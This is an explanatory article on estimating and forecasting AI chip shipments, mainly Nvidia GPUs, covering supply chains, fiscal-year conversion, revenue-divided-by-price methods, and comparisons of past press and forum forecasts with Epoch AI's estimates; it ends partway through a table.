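# Forecasting annual GPU shipments: methods, assumptions and results

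## What a GPU shipment forecast counts and how it is made

A GPU shipment forecast estimates how many AI processors chip makers will deliver to customers in a coming quarter or year. Nvidia's AI chips are called GPUs, or graphics processing units, because they descend from processors for computer graphics. Many forecasts also include other accelerators, such as Google's TPUs. An accelerator is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Few makers publish how many they sell, so a forecaster usually has to estimate last year's shipments before projecting next year's.

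Investors use GPU shipment forecasts to judge a chip maker's future revenue. Export-control officials and their advisers use them to estimate how much a sale abroad would reduce supply at home. People who project AI training use them to estimate how much computing power developers will have. A main public source for these projections is *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

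### The makers and their chips

The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and more than 66% of the computing power. Google came second by number, mainly with TPUs for its own data centers, and Amazon (Trainium), AMD (Instinct) and Huawei (Ascend) had smaller shares. Most of these companies only design their chips, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes nearly all of them. Huawei has relied on a separate manufacturing chain since US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

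The total depends on which products the analyst includes. Epoch AI leaves out Nvidia's gaming and self-driving chips and rounds sales of the L40, a lower-grade data center GPU, down to zero. It also leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips and several startups' products, which it believes together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

Nvidia has replaced its main design about every two years. The dates and shares below for the generations up to Blackwell come from Epoch AI. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it had begun shipping Rubin racks, and Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported sales from Rubin's first quarter. Vera Rubin systems pair Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's Vera central processors.

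| Generation | Main chips | First shipments | Place in Nvidia's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | June 2020 | Dominant through late 2022 |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Late 2022 (H200 in 2024) | About 80% of AI chip revenue in 2023 and 2024 |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | Late 2024 (B300 in mid-2025) | Majority by mid-2025 |
| Rubin | Rubin GPUs in Vera Rubin systems | August to October 2026 | $20 billion in its first quarter, nearly a fifth of data center revenue |

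Nvidia also made reduced versions for China to comply with US export rules: the A800, the H800 and later the H20. Sales of different generations overlap, which complicates any estimate that depends on each chip's share of sales. Blackwell brought in nearly 70% of Nvidia's data center compute revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2025, yet sales of H100s and H200s rose the next quarter.

### From wafer to data center

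A chip begins on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimeters across. The factory builds the circuits on the whole wafer at once, in hundreds of steps, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. A packaging plant then cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces, called dies, and tests them. The yield, or share of dies without defects, is typically 50% to 85% for advanced chips and falls as dies get larger, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. One wafer gives dozens of usable accelerator dies.

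A compute die is of little use without fast memory beside it. This is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it and send it to TSMC, which joins it to the compute dies in a process called CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate). TSMC places the memory and dies side by side on an interposer, a base layer that carries signals between them, and mounts the result on a substrate. If this step fails, TSMC has to discard the attached dies and memory too. The finished unit is called a package. A Blackwell or Rubin package holds two large compute dies and counts here as one GPU, though Nvidia has counted each die as a GPU in some of its figures.

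Packages then go into servers. A typical H100 server holds eight GPUs. The most common Blackwell system is the NVL72, a cabinet, or rack, with 72 GPU packages and 36 central processors. Nvidia sells some complete servers, but other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, appear to assemble most servers that use its GPUs. A GPU that Nvidia has shipped may therefore still need to be built into a server before it reaches a data center.

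### Produced, shipped, sold and running

Because these steps take months, forecasts that count different things can place the same chip in different years. Suppose Nvidia ships and sells a GPU on February 2, 2026. Based on Epoch AI's typical lags, TSMC finished its compute dies about ten weeks before shipment, in late November 2025, and began packaging them with memory about eight weeks before shipment, in early December. An analyst who counts wafers or packaging capacity places this GPU in 2025, while one who counts shipments places it in 2026. Nvidia records the sale in fiscal 2027, and an analyst who counts running chips includes the GPU only once the customer switches it on.

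Chips can also sit unsold for much longer. When the US government restricted exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 of them on hand, by Epoch AI's estimate, and wrote down their value. TSMC had used wafers, memory and packaging capacity to make those chips, but they brought in no revenue at the time. Reuters reported about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, publishes annual figures for both production and sales. It produced 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436.

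The gap between shipment and revenue is usually smaller. A company recognizes revenue (records a sale in its accounts) once the buyer has taken control of the goods, so if a chip ships at the end of a quarter and still awaits the customer's acceptance, its revenue can be recorded in the next quarter. Most revenue-based estimates treat the shipment and revenue dates as the same.

Delivered chips may wait for installation or electricity. In the quarter to October 2026, Vera Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Microsoft and several other customers but "coming online soon" at SpaceXSI. Companies do not always say which stage they mean. Amazon announced in February 2026 that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean that they had arrived or that they were in use. Epoch AI tries to count chips delivered and ready for installation, whether or not they are online, but its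 estimates for Google's TPUs follow production at Broadcom, which supplies them.

### Fiscal and calendar years

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January and is numbered for the year in which it ends, so it runs about 11 months ahead of the calendar year. Fiscal 2026 ended on January 25, 2026 and covers most of calendar 2025. Treating its revenue as calendar 2026 revenue misdates it by almost a year. This matters because revenue is growing quickly. Nvidia (2026) reported a 65% increase for fiscal 2026, to $215.9 billion. News headlines may also use calendar years. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) covers the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, which Nvidia calls the third quarter of fiscal 2027.

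The periods also differ slightly in length. Nvidia's fourth quarter of fiscal 2027 has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion for that quarter, which is 12% more than the previous quarter's $115.8 billion but only about 4% more per week.

Epoch AI divides fiscal-quarter sales between calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter. This is slightly inaccurate when sales are rising quickly or a new generation is replacing an old one. Broadcom's fiscal quarters run about two months ahead of calendar quarters, so the TPU figures need the same adjustment.

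### Four routes to a number

The most common method is to divide revenue by price. AMD disclosed that it sold more than $5 billion of Instinct chips in 2024, and reports put the price of the MI300X, its main model that year, at $10,000 to $15,000. If all of them had been MI300Xs, $5 billion would mean between about 330,000 and 500,000 chips, a range due entirely to the uncertain price. GPU revenue can be uncertain too, since companies report revenue for whole divisions and sometimes change the divisions. In its results for February to April 2026, Nvidia introduced new categories based on type of customer, but it still reported $60.4 billion for compute and $14.8 billion for networking equipment under the old ones. Without that split, an analyst would have to guess how much of the revenue came from GPUs.

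A second method estimates shipments by dividing the supply of a component by the amount each chip needs. For packaging, the number of chips equals the number of CoWoS wafers, times the packages that fit on a wafer, times the packaging yield. The amount needed per chip varies by model. A B200 carries 192 gigabytes of HBM and a B300 carries 288, so the memory for three B200s is enough for only two B300s. The think tank IFP applied this method to export policy and found that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 B200s if memory makers cannot expand supply.

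This arithmetic gives only the maximum output that the scarcest component allows, and which component is scarcest changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 99% of CoWoS packaging capacity in the first quarter of 2025. Their share fell to 84% by the fourth quarter as TSMC expanded capacity, while their share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) reached 97%. A forecast for late 2025 based on packaging capacity alone would therefore have been too high.

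Sometimes a company discloses how many chips it sold, but the figure may still need adjusting. Cambricon reported selling 117,436 chips in 2025, a total that includes small processors for devices outside data centers. Epoch AI used the revenue from these processors to estimate that there were about 7,200 of them, then subtracted them to get roughly 110,000 AI accelerators.

Analysts can also estimate shipments by adding up buyers' purchases, using reported purchases, customers' statements and the size of known data centers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses this kind of evidence to allocate chips to companies. Buyer counts are also a useful check on the other methods. Cambricon's largest customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, provided 79.1% of its revenue in 2024, and ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 chips. Dividing 20,000 by 79.1% gives a total of about 25,300 chips, close to the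 25,000 that Epoch AI derived from Cambricon's annual report. But buyers rarely publish complete lists of their purchases, and a count that misses smaller buyers will be too low.

All four methods can estimate shipments for a past year. A forecast also needs an assumption about the future, such as a company's revenue outlook, planned factory capacity or a growth rate. Even estimates for past quarters are uncertain. In most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is roughly twice the lower bound.

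### The arithmetic

Three identities cover most of the calculations. In the first two, the sum runs over every chip model sold in the period.

- Revenue = sum of (units × price)
- Compute = sum of (units × performance per chip)
- Next year's units = this year's units × growth factor

To turn the first identity into a unit count, an analyst needs the product mix, which is each model's share of revenue. Multiplying that share by total revenue and dividing by the model's price gives the number of units of that model, and adding up the models gives total units. Mistaking a $15,000 chip for a $25,000 one changes the count even when the revenue figure is exact.

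The second identity needs a common unit of performance. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak computing speed divided by that of an Nvidia H100. Epoch AI measures speed in dense 8-bit operations per second. "8-bit" is the precision of the numbers, which AI companies now use widely, and "dense" means that the figure excludes a speed-up some chips offer when many of the numbers are zero. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Older chips count for less than one each. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) converts an estimated 147,645 A100s for early 2022 to 46,554 H100-equivalents, or about 0.32 each. These ratios come from the chips' specifications, and performance in use can differ.

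Errors in the growth factor compound from year to year. Growth of 50% a year for three years multiplies shipments by about 3.4, while 60% multiplies them by about 4.1, a fifth more.

Total compute can grow much faster than the number of chips shipped. In an invented example, a company ships 4 million chips in year 1, each with a performance of 1. In year 2, it ships 3 million of the same chips and 2 million of a new model with a performance of 2.5. Unit shipments rise by 25%, while total compute doubles.

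| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old chips (performance 1) | 4 million | 3 million | −25% |
| New chips (performance 2.5) | 0 | 2 million | |
| Total units | 4 million | 5 million | +25% |
| Total compute | 4 million | 3 + (2 × 2.5) = 8 million | +100% |

Unit shipments grow by 25% while compute doubles, because average performance per chip rises from 1 to 1.6 (1.25 × 1.6 = 2). A forecaster who assumed that compute grew at the same rate as shipments would expect 5 million units of compute in year 2 instead of 8 million.

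Google's TPUs followed a similar pattern in 2026. Broadcom's shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters, to roughly 800,000 chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The total computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the average chip's computing power also rose, from about 2.1 H100-equivalents to 2.5.

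## Early estimates for 2023 to 2025 from revenue and buyer counts

In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia would ship about 500,000 H100s that year and 1.5 million to 2 million in 2024. Over the next year and a half, research firms and independent writers published several more estimates for 2023 to 2025. To assess their accuracy, this section compares these forecasts with Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates of Nvidia shipments, which are based on revenue and prices. Epoch AI's figures are also estimates, but they draw on accounts that Nvidia published after most of the forecasts were made.

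### The press forecast for 2024

Three people familiar with Nvidia's plans told the newspaper that the company intended to at least triple H100 production. Nvidia had already sold out well into 2024, so the forecast depended on supply. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to Reportedly Triple Output of Compute GPUs in 2024*, a wafer yields at most 65 H100 dies, so two million chips would need about 31,000 wafers. TSMC was making about 150,000 wafers a month with comparable technology, though Nvidia had to share that capacity with Apple, AMD and others. CoWoS packaging was a tighter limit, because TSMC was already struggling to meet demand for it.

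Quarterly estimates from Epoch AI add up to 2.67 million H100s and H200s shipped in 2024, a third more than the top of the forecast range. (The H200 is an H100 with more memory.) The newspaper's sources were about right on growth, since the same estimates put 2023 shipments at about 890,000 H100s, a third of the 2024 total. Their forecast was too low because it started from a figure of 500,000 for 2023. Packaging capacity grew at a similar pace, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

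Other counts soon suggested that 500,000 was too low. Omdia, a technology research firm, estimated that Nvidia had shipped 900 tons of H100s in the second quarter of 2023, or about 300,000 chips. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA Reportedly Shipping 900 Tons of H100 AI GPUs This Quarter*, noted that Omdia had not explained why it measured by weight. Omdia's count was probably too high, since Epoch AI later estimated about 150,000 H100s for the quarter, plus 32,000 of the H800s made for China.

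In November 2023, Omdia estimated that Nvidia had sold nearly 500,000 A100s and H100s in the quarter that ended in October. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*, left out the A100s, so readers could easily mistake the total for H100 sales alone. Epoch AI's figure for July to September, including the versions for China, is about 400,000. Part of the difference arises because Nvidia's fiscal quarter ended a month later and sales were rising fast.

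### TechInsights' count of all data center GPUs

TechInsights, a semiconductor research firm, estimated that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data center GPUs in 2023, over seven times the Financial Times figure for H100s. The firm gave the trade publication CRN a rounded figure of 3.8 million for the article *Google Was The Third Biggest Data Center Processor Supplier Last Year*.

Most of the gap arises because the press forecast covered one model, while TechInsights counted every GPU that Nvidia sold for data centers, including cheaper cards. eTeknix's *Nvidia Ships Nearly 4 Million Data-Center GPUs in 2023* gives TechInsights' revenue figure as $36.2 billion, or about $9,600 per GPU. An A100 cost at least $10,000 and an H100 well over $20,000, so a large share of the 3.76 million GPUs must have been cheaper products.

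Epoch AI counts only the main AI chips, and its 2023 total is 1.29 million: 890,000 H100s, 116,000 H800s, and 286,000 A100s and A800s. Subtracting these from TechInsights' count leaves almost 2.5 million other GPUs. Epoch AI's narrower scope may not explain all of them. Epoch AI assumes an average H100 price of about $30,700 in 2023. At that price, the main AI chips would account for about $34 billion of the $36.2 billion in revenue, leaving about $800 for each remaining card, which looks too low for data center hardware. At $25,000 per H100, the remainder rises to about $2,800 per card, which is more believable. Either H100s were cheaper than Epoch AI assumes, or one of the two counts is too high.

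TechInsights' figures also show that a count of all GPUs reveals little about the AI boom. Shipments rose by 42% from 2022 to 2023, while revenue more than tripled from $10.9 billion. The average price more than doubled as customers moved to H100s.

### A forum estimate from revenue and known purchases

In late 2024, a writer on an online forum estimated how much computing power Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon and xAI would have at the end of 2024 and at the end of 2025. The writer estimated Nvidia's total shipments and then divided them among buyers.

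For 2023, the writer estimated "something in the 1m range" of H100-equivalents, using Nvidia's data center revenue of about $42 billion and reports that Microsoft and Meta had each received 150,000 H100s. The writer did not show the calculation, but other figures in the post give a similar total. In Bloomberg data of unclear date, Microsoft accounted for 15% of Nvidia's revenue and Meta for 13%. If their 300,000 H100s represented 28% of sales, total sales were equivalent to about 1.07 million H100s. Epoch AI's later figure is 1.10 million.

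The sources for 2024 conflicted. Reports from earlier in the year put production at 1.5 million to 2 million H100s, the same range as the 2023 press forecast. Another estimate put production at 1.5 million Hopper GPUs in the fourth quarter alone. Scaling the other quarters by revenue gave an upper bound of 5 million for the year.

The writer preferred the higher figure because the lower one was inconsistent with Nvidia's revenue. Data center revenue for 2024 was heading for about $110 billion. Sales of 2 million chips would imply $55,000 per chip, about twice the price of an H100. Sales of 5 million would imply only about $20,000 per H100-equivalent, which the writer thought was too low. Assuming $25,000 instead gave an estimate of about 4 million chips.

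The 4 million figure was the better choice, since Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped 3.84 million GPUs in 2024. But the writer used it as a count of H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's total for those is only 3.32 million. The gap between Epoch AI's two totals is mainly due to the H20, the slower chip for China, which made up almost a million of the units. An H20 cost about $12,000 but had only 15% of an H100's computing speed, so buyers paid about $80,000 per H100-equivalent. The fourth-quarter figure was also too high, since Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped about 1 million Hopper chips that quarter, including H20s.

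For 2025, the writer started with a projection of 6.5 million to 7 million GPUs and split it into 2 million Hoppers and 5 million Blackwells, based on the expected capacity of two types of CoWoS packaging and the expected speed of Blackwell's launch. Separately, the writer projected data center revenue of $173 billion, up 57% from 2024.

| Year | Forum estimate | Epoch AI's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
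| 2023 | About 1 million H100-equivalents | 1.10 million H100-equivalents |
| 2024 | About 4 million H100-equivalents | 3.32 million H100-equivalents (3.84 million GPUs) |
| 2025 | 6.5 to 7 million GPUs: 2 million Hopper, 5 million Blackwell | About 4.4 million GPUs: 1.3 million Hopper, 3.1 million Blackwell |

The last figure in the table is partly an extrapolation. Epoch AI's data stop on October 26, 2025, at 3.58 million GPUs for the year. If Nvidia had kept shipping at October's rate, it would have reached 4.3 million by the end of December. Raising that rate by 22%, to match the growth in Nvidia's data center revenue in the next quarter, gives 4.5 million. Nvidia's own Blackwell count is higher than Epoch AI's, but not by enough to reach 5 million.

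The projection for 2025 was therefore about 50% to 60% too high in units but slightly too low in revenue. It was based on a forecast of $177 billion in data center revenue for fiscal 2026. Nvidia's total revenue that year was $215.9 billion, so its data center revenue was about $194 billion if the writer's assumed 90% share is right.

The two projections were inconsistent. The writer assumed in a footnote that a Blackwell cost 60% to 70% more than a Hopper, or about $41,000 if a Hopper cost $25,000. At those prices, 2 million Hoppers and 5 million Blackwells would have brought in about $256 billion, far more than the $173 billion the writer expected. With the same prices and mix of chips, $173 billion would buy 4.7 million GPUs, which is close to the later estimate. The writer had used revenue to check the 2024 count but did not do the same for 2025.

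The Hopper shortfall has a separate explanation, the April 2025 export restrictions. The number of H20s that Nvidia could not sell after the restrictions roughly equals the difference between the forecast and the later estimate.

In the longest objection in the comments, a commenter argued that a company's GPU count is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run, because most GPUs run finished models or smaller experiments. The post cited an expected $3 billion in training costs for OpenAI in 2024. The commenter noted that, at $2 per H100 per hour, this would pay for 300,000 H100s for six months, and no known training system was that large. A more typical run at the time used 20,000 H100s for four months and cost about $120 million. The objection doesn't affect the shipment estimates, but it weakens any forecast of AI training that scales directly with them.

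Another commenter asked for a breakdown by country. The writer replied that 40% of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter came from the US, but that the final customer could be in a different place from the direct customer.

### Counting from the buyer's side

That reply illustrates a general problem with Nvidia's customer data, which is that many direct customers build servers for someone else. The forum writer warned that a widely quoted figure, 46% of revenue from four customers, referred to direct customers and so did not show who ended up with the chips.

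Omdia tries to identify the final owners of GPUs by combining data on companies' capital spending and server shipments with information from suppliers, according to a Financial Times article that the NZ Herald republished. The table gives Omdia's estimates for 2024. Data Center Dynamics reported the figure for xAI and Tesla, and Epoch AI reported the one for Oracle.

| Buyer | Hopper chips bought in 2024, according to Omdia |
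|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 |
| ByteDance | About 230,000, including H20s |
| Tencent | About 230,000, including H20s |
| Meta | 224,000 |
| xAI and Tesla | About 200,000 |
| Amazon | 196,000 |
| Google | 169,000 |
| Oracle | 125,000 |

These purchases add up to 1.86 million chips, about half of the 3.63 million Hoppers, including H20s, that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia shipped. Some of the rest went to smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI. The largest of them, CoreWeave, disclosed in a securities filing that its fleet grew from 53,000 to 250,000 GPUs during 2024, an increase of 197,000, which is about as many as Omdia counted for Amazon. Smuggled chips are harder to trace because their buyers have reason to hide the purchases. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers took more than 100,000 A100s and H100s to China in 2024.

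Omdia may also have undercounted the large buyers. Nvidia attributed about 45% to 50% of its data center revenue to cloud providers in the quarters of 2024 for which Epoch AI lists a figure. But Omdia's numbers for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle total 975,000 GPUs, or 37% of the H100s and H200s in Epoch AI's estimate.

Meta's purchase plans offer a more direct check, but they have been interpreted in two ways. According to Epoch AI, Meta said in January 2024 that it would buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, which would make Omdia's count of 224,000 look low. The forum writer took a similar figure, 350,000 H100s, as the total Meta would own by the end of 2024. That would fit Omdia's counts well, since 150,000 for 2023 and 224,000 for 2024 add up to 374,000.

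Meta also said it would have 600,000 H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2024. The forum writer assumed that most of the remainder would be H200s, with some Blackwells. Omdia's figures suggest instead that the remainder was AMD's MI300 chips, of which Meta bought 173,000. At Epoch AI's ratio of about 1.3 H100-equivalents per MI300X, these add roughly 230,000, which brings the total to about 600,000.

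A commenter had asked about AMD. The writer replied that AMD's data center revenue was only about 12% of Nvidia's and was unlikely to affect the overall picture. Because AMD's 2024 shipments came to about 550,000 H100-equivalents, a sixth of Nvidia's, leaving AMD out was a fair approximation for the whole market, but not for Meta.

The mistake carried over into the estimate for Microsoft. The writer took Meta's 600,000 as a measure of its Nvidia chips and, from the two companies' shares of Nvidia's revenue, estimated that Microsoft had 25% to 50% more, or 750,000 to 900,000. The starting figure was too high, but the ratio was too low, which partly offset the error. Omdia and Bloomberg both later put Microsoft's 2024 purchases at about twice Meta's. Omdia's counts for 2023 and 2024 give Microsoft about 635,000 Hoppers, while applying Epoch AI's 21% share to Nvidia's sales outside China since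 2022 gives a little over 900,000 H100-equivalents.

Buyer-side evidence is most useful for chips that companies design for themselves, which never appear in Nvidia's revenue. Omdia estimated that Google and Meta each deployed about 1.5 million of their own chips in 2024, Amazon 1.3 million and Microsoft 200,000. The forum writer based an estimate for Google on its capital spending, which was about $13 billion in the third quarter of 2024. The writer attributed between $4.5 billion and $7 billion of this to servers. At the middle of that range, subtracting about $1.8 billion for Nvidia GPUs left just under $4 billion for TPUs, about twice the GPU spending. From that ratio the writer estimated that Google would have 1 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Epoch AI's later figures imply about 1.3 million.

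A buyer count can also differ from a seller's accounts because of timing. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's Ramp*, Nvidia records revenue for a batch of H100s in July, four to five months after production starts. The server maker Supermicro may not record its sale until October. An analyst who tracks completed servers would therefore count those chips a quarter later than one who uses Nvidia's results.

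Orders are even less reliable because customers can cancel or postpone them. For 2025, the forum writer used reported orders for GB200s, the Blackwell systems that include Nvidia's own central processors. Microsoft had reportedly ordered 700,000 to 1.4 million, Google 400,000 and Amazon 360,000. The writer took 1 million for Microsoft and subtracted 15% for chips that would arrive in 2024, leaving 850,000. According to Epoch AI, overheating in the NVL72 racks then led customers to cancel or delay some orders. If Microsoft received 21% of the roughly 3.1 million Blackwells shipped in 2025, in line with its share of Nvidia's data center revenue, it got about 650,000.

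## Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia shipments from revenue and prices

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Nvidia has shipped by dividing revenue by price. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *Data on AI Chip Sales*, describe a calculation with five steps:

1. Take the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for data center compute.
2. Remove the part that comes from software and cloud services.
3. Split the rest among chip models.
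4. Divide each model's revenue by its average price.
5. Convert Nvidia's fiscal quarters to calendar quarters.

Epoch AI has more confidence in its Nvidia estimates than in those for any other company, largely because Nvidia reports compute revenue directly. AMD reports its AI chips together with its server processors, so Epoch AI has to guess the split. It puts AMD's AI chip revenue for the second quarter of 2025 between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion, a wide range to which chip prices add further uncertainty.

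### Fiscal 2024 as an example

Nvidia's data center division has two parts, compute and networking. Compute includes GPUs, central processors and the connections between them. Networking includes the cables and switches that join servers into clusters, and Epoch AI mostly ignores it when counting chips.

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Data center revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (February 2022 to January 2023) | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
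| 2024 (February 2023 to January 2024) | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| 2025 (February 2024 to January 2025) | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| 2026, first three quarters (February to October 2025) | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

Nvidia gave no separate networking figure for fiscal 2023, so Epoch AI estimated that year's compute figure by assuming that compute made up 75% of the total.

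Nvidia's compute revenue also includes some software and cloud services, which brought in about $2 billion of about $100 billion in compute revenue in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95% to 99% of compute revenue. Nvidia's cloud service runs mostly on chips that Nvidia has sold to other companies and rents back, so it adds few chips beyond those sold.

If hardware made up 97% of the $38.9 billion in revenue for fiscal 2024, and H100s made up 80% of that hardware revenue, H100 sales came to $30.2 billion. At $30,700 per chip, the middle of Epoch AI's 2023 price range of $27,000 to $35,000, Nvidia would have shipped about 980,000 H100s. The low price would give 1.12 million chips and the high price 860,000.

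The 80% is Epoch AI's rounded share for 2023 and 2024 together. Converting its quarterly table back to fiscal quarters implies about 1.02 million H100s for fiscal 2024, which would be 83% of hardware revenue at the same price.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped 890,000 H100s in calendar 2023, about 130,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024, although the two periods share 11 months. The totals differ because the fiscal year leaves out January 2023, when Nvidia shipped roughly 14,000 H100s, and includes most of January 2024, when it shipped nearly 150,000.

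### Splitting revenue among chips

Nvidia doesn't regularly report sales by model, so Epoch AI relies on what executives tell investors. For example, after the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia said Blackwell had brought in $11 billion. It described B300 sales as "tens of billions" of dollars by July 2025, which Epoch AI took to mean perhaps half of Blackwell revenue. The B300's share reached two-thirds in the following quarter.

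The split matters in fiscal 2025, for example, because Nvidia sold chips at three very different prices. Epoch AI assigns revenue from China, about 13% of the total, to the H20. Subtracting that and the $11 billion for Blackwell from hardware revenue leaves about $75 billion for the H100 and H200.

| Chip | Revenue in fiscal 2025 | Price | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million |
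| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million |
| B200 | $11.0 billion | $37,000 | 0.30 million |
| Total | $99.2 billion | $24,600 on average | 4.03 million |

The H20 brought in 13% of the revenue but made up 26% of the chips. Dividing all the revenue by the H100's price would give 3.5 million chips, half a million too few. Analysts cited by Reuters put H20 shipments at about 1 million in 2024, close to the 963,000 in Epoch AI's table. Epoch AI also used the Reuters report to choose its H20 price, which weakens the agreement as evidence.

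Epoch AI counts the H200 with the H100, and the B100, a less powerful Blackwell GPU, with the B200. It leaves out the L40, so any revenue from that product is included in the H100 total.

### Choosing a price

The price in this calculation has to be the compute revenue that Nvidia earns for each GPU it ships. That can differ from the price of a bare chip, because Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers. Epoch AI uses these ranges:

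| Chip | Price range | Central price |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H100 in 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $30,700 |
| H100 and H200 in 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $28,200 |
| H100 and H200 in 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 |
| H20 in 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H20 in 2025 | $10,000–13,000 | $11,400 |
| B200 | $33,000–42,000 | About $37,000 |
| B300 | $38,000–49,000 | About $43,000 |

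The central price is the geometric mean of the low and high prices, which is the square root of their product. It is slightly lower than their ordinary average.

Reports of the H100's price vary partly because some are for chips and others for servers. In May 2023, SemiAnalysis estimated that the eight GPUs in one of Nvidia's H100 servers cost $195,000, or about $24,000 each, while the whole server cost about $34,000 per GPU. CNBC reported in March 2024 that analysts put the price at $25,000 to $40,000, without saying whether they meant the chip or the server. By September 2024, SemiAnalysis quoted $20,000 to $23,000 for the chip after a price cut. Epoch AI is least sure about prices in 2023, when H100s were scarce.

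One 2023 estimate put Nvidia-built servers at only 20% of the company's data center revenue. If a complete server sells for 38% more than its GPUs alone, the other parts would make up about 5% or 6% of data center revenue, and some of this would count as networking. Revenue per GPU would be the full 38% higher only if Nvidia sold every H100 in its own servers.

The H200 adds a smaller uncertainty, because Nvidia has never said how many of its Hoppers were H200s. At least one analyst expected them to be the majority from the second half of 2024. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, compared with the H100's 80, and at $10 to $20 per gigabyte the extra memory costs about $1,000. Nvidia's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) is about 75%, so its prices are about four times its production costs. If Nvidia applied that margin to the extra memory, an H200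 would cost buyers about $4,000 more than an H100. If half of a year's Hoppers were H200s, the average price would rise by $2,000, or about 7%.

Blackwell prices are harder to estimate because Nvidia sells most of these chips in NVL72 racks, whose price includes a lot of networking equipment. SemiAnalysis estimated that a rack of B200s costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Networking made up 18% of Nvidia's data center revenue at the time, and Epoch AI treats this as a rough upper limit on networking's share of the rack's price. Removing 18% leaves $36,000 to $40,000 per GPU.

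Other evidence suggests a lower price. The bank HSBC put the rack at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU before subtracting any networking. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2024 that a B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI also estimated that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, which implies a price of $25,000 to $32,000 at a margin of 75% to 80%. It considers this method less reliable because Nvidia doesn't disclose its margin on individual chips. Epoch AI settled on $35,000 to $40,000, then widened the range to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

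For the B300, Epoch AI adds 10% to 20% to the B200's price. HSBC estimates that a B300 rack costs $3 million, 15% more than a B200 rack. The B300 also has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200, which would add about $6,000 to its price by the same reasoning as for the H200. Apple reportedly paid more, $3.7 million to $4 million per rack, but it buys fewer AI chips than the big cloud companies and probably gets smaller discounts.

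### How a price error changes the count

Because the calculation divides revenue by price, an error in the price moves the count in the opposite direction. A price 10% too high makes the count 9% too low, while a price 10% too low makes it 11% too high. A price 20% too low makes the count 25% too high.

If the price estimate is wrong by the same percentage every year, the error cancels out of the growth rate. Suppose the true price is $25,000 in two consecutive years but an analyst uses $30,000 for both. Both shipment counts will be a sixth too low, but the growth between them will be correct. However, the percentage error is unlikely to stay the same when new GPU generations are introduced.

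An error in the assumed mix of chips can push the estimated chip count and total computing power in opposite directions. For example, moving $1 billion of fiscal 2025 revenue from H100s to H20s replaces about 35,000 H100s with 82,000 H20s, which together have only as much computing power as 12,000 H100s.

### Shipments from 2022 to 2025

Adding up the quarters in Epoch AI's January 2026 table gives these totals, in thousands of chips:

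| Chip | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to October 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 731 | 286 | 0 | 0 |
| H100 and H200 | 39 | 889 | 2,672 | 707 |
| H800 | 0 | 116 | 0 | 0 |
| H20 | 0 | 0 | 963 | 533 |
| B200 | 0 | 0 | 201 | 1,401 |
| B300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 937 |
| Total | 769 | 1,292 | 3,836 | 3,577 |

The 2022 column leaves out most of January, because the data start with a fiscal quarter that began on January 31.

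The last full quarter in the table is July to September 2025, when Nvidia shipped about 1.03 million chips:

| Chip | Central estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
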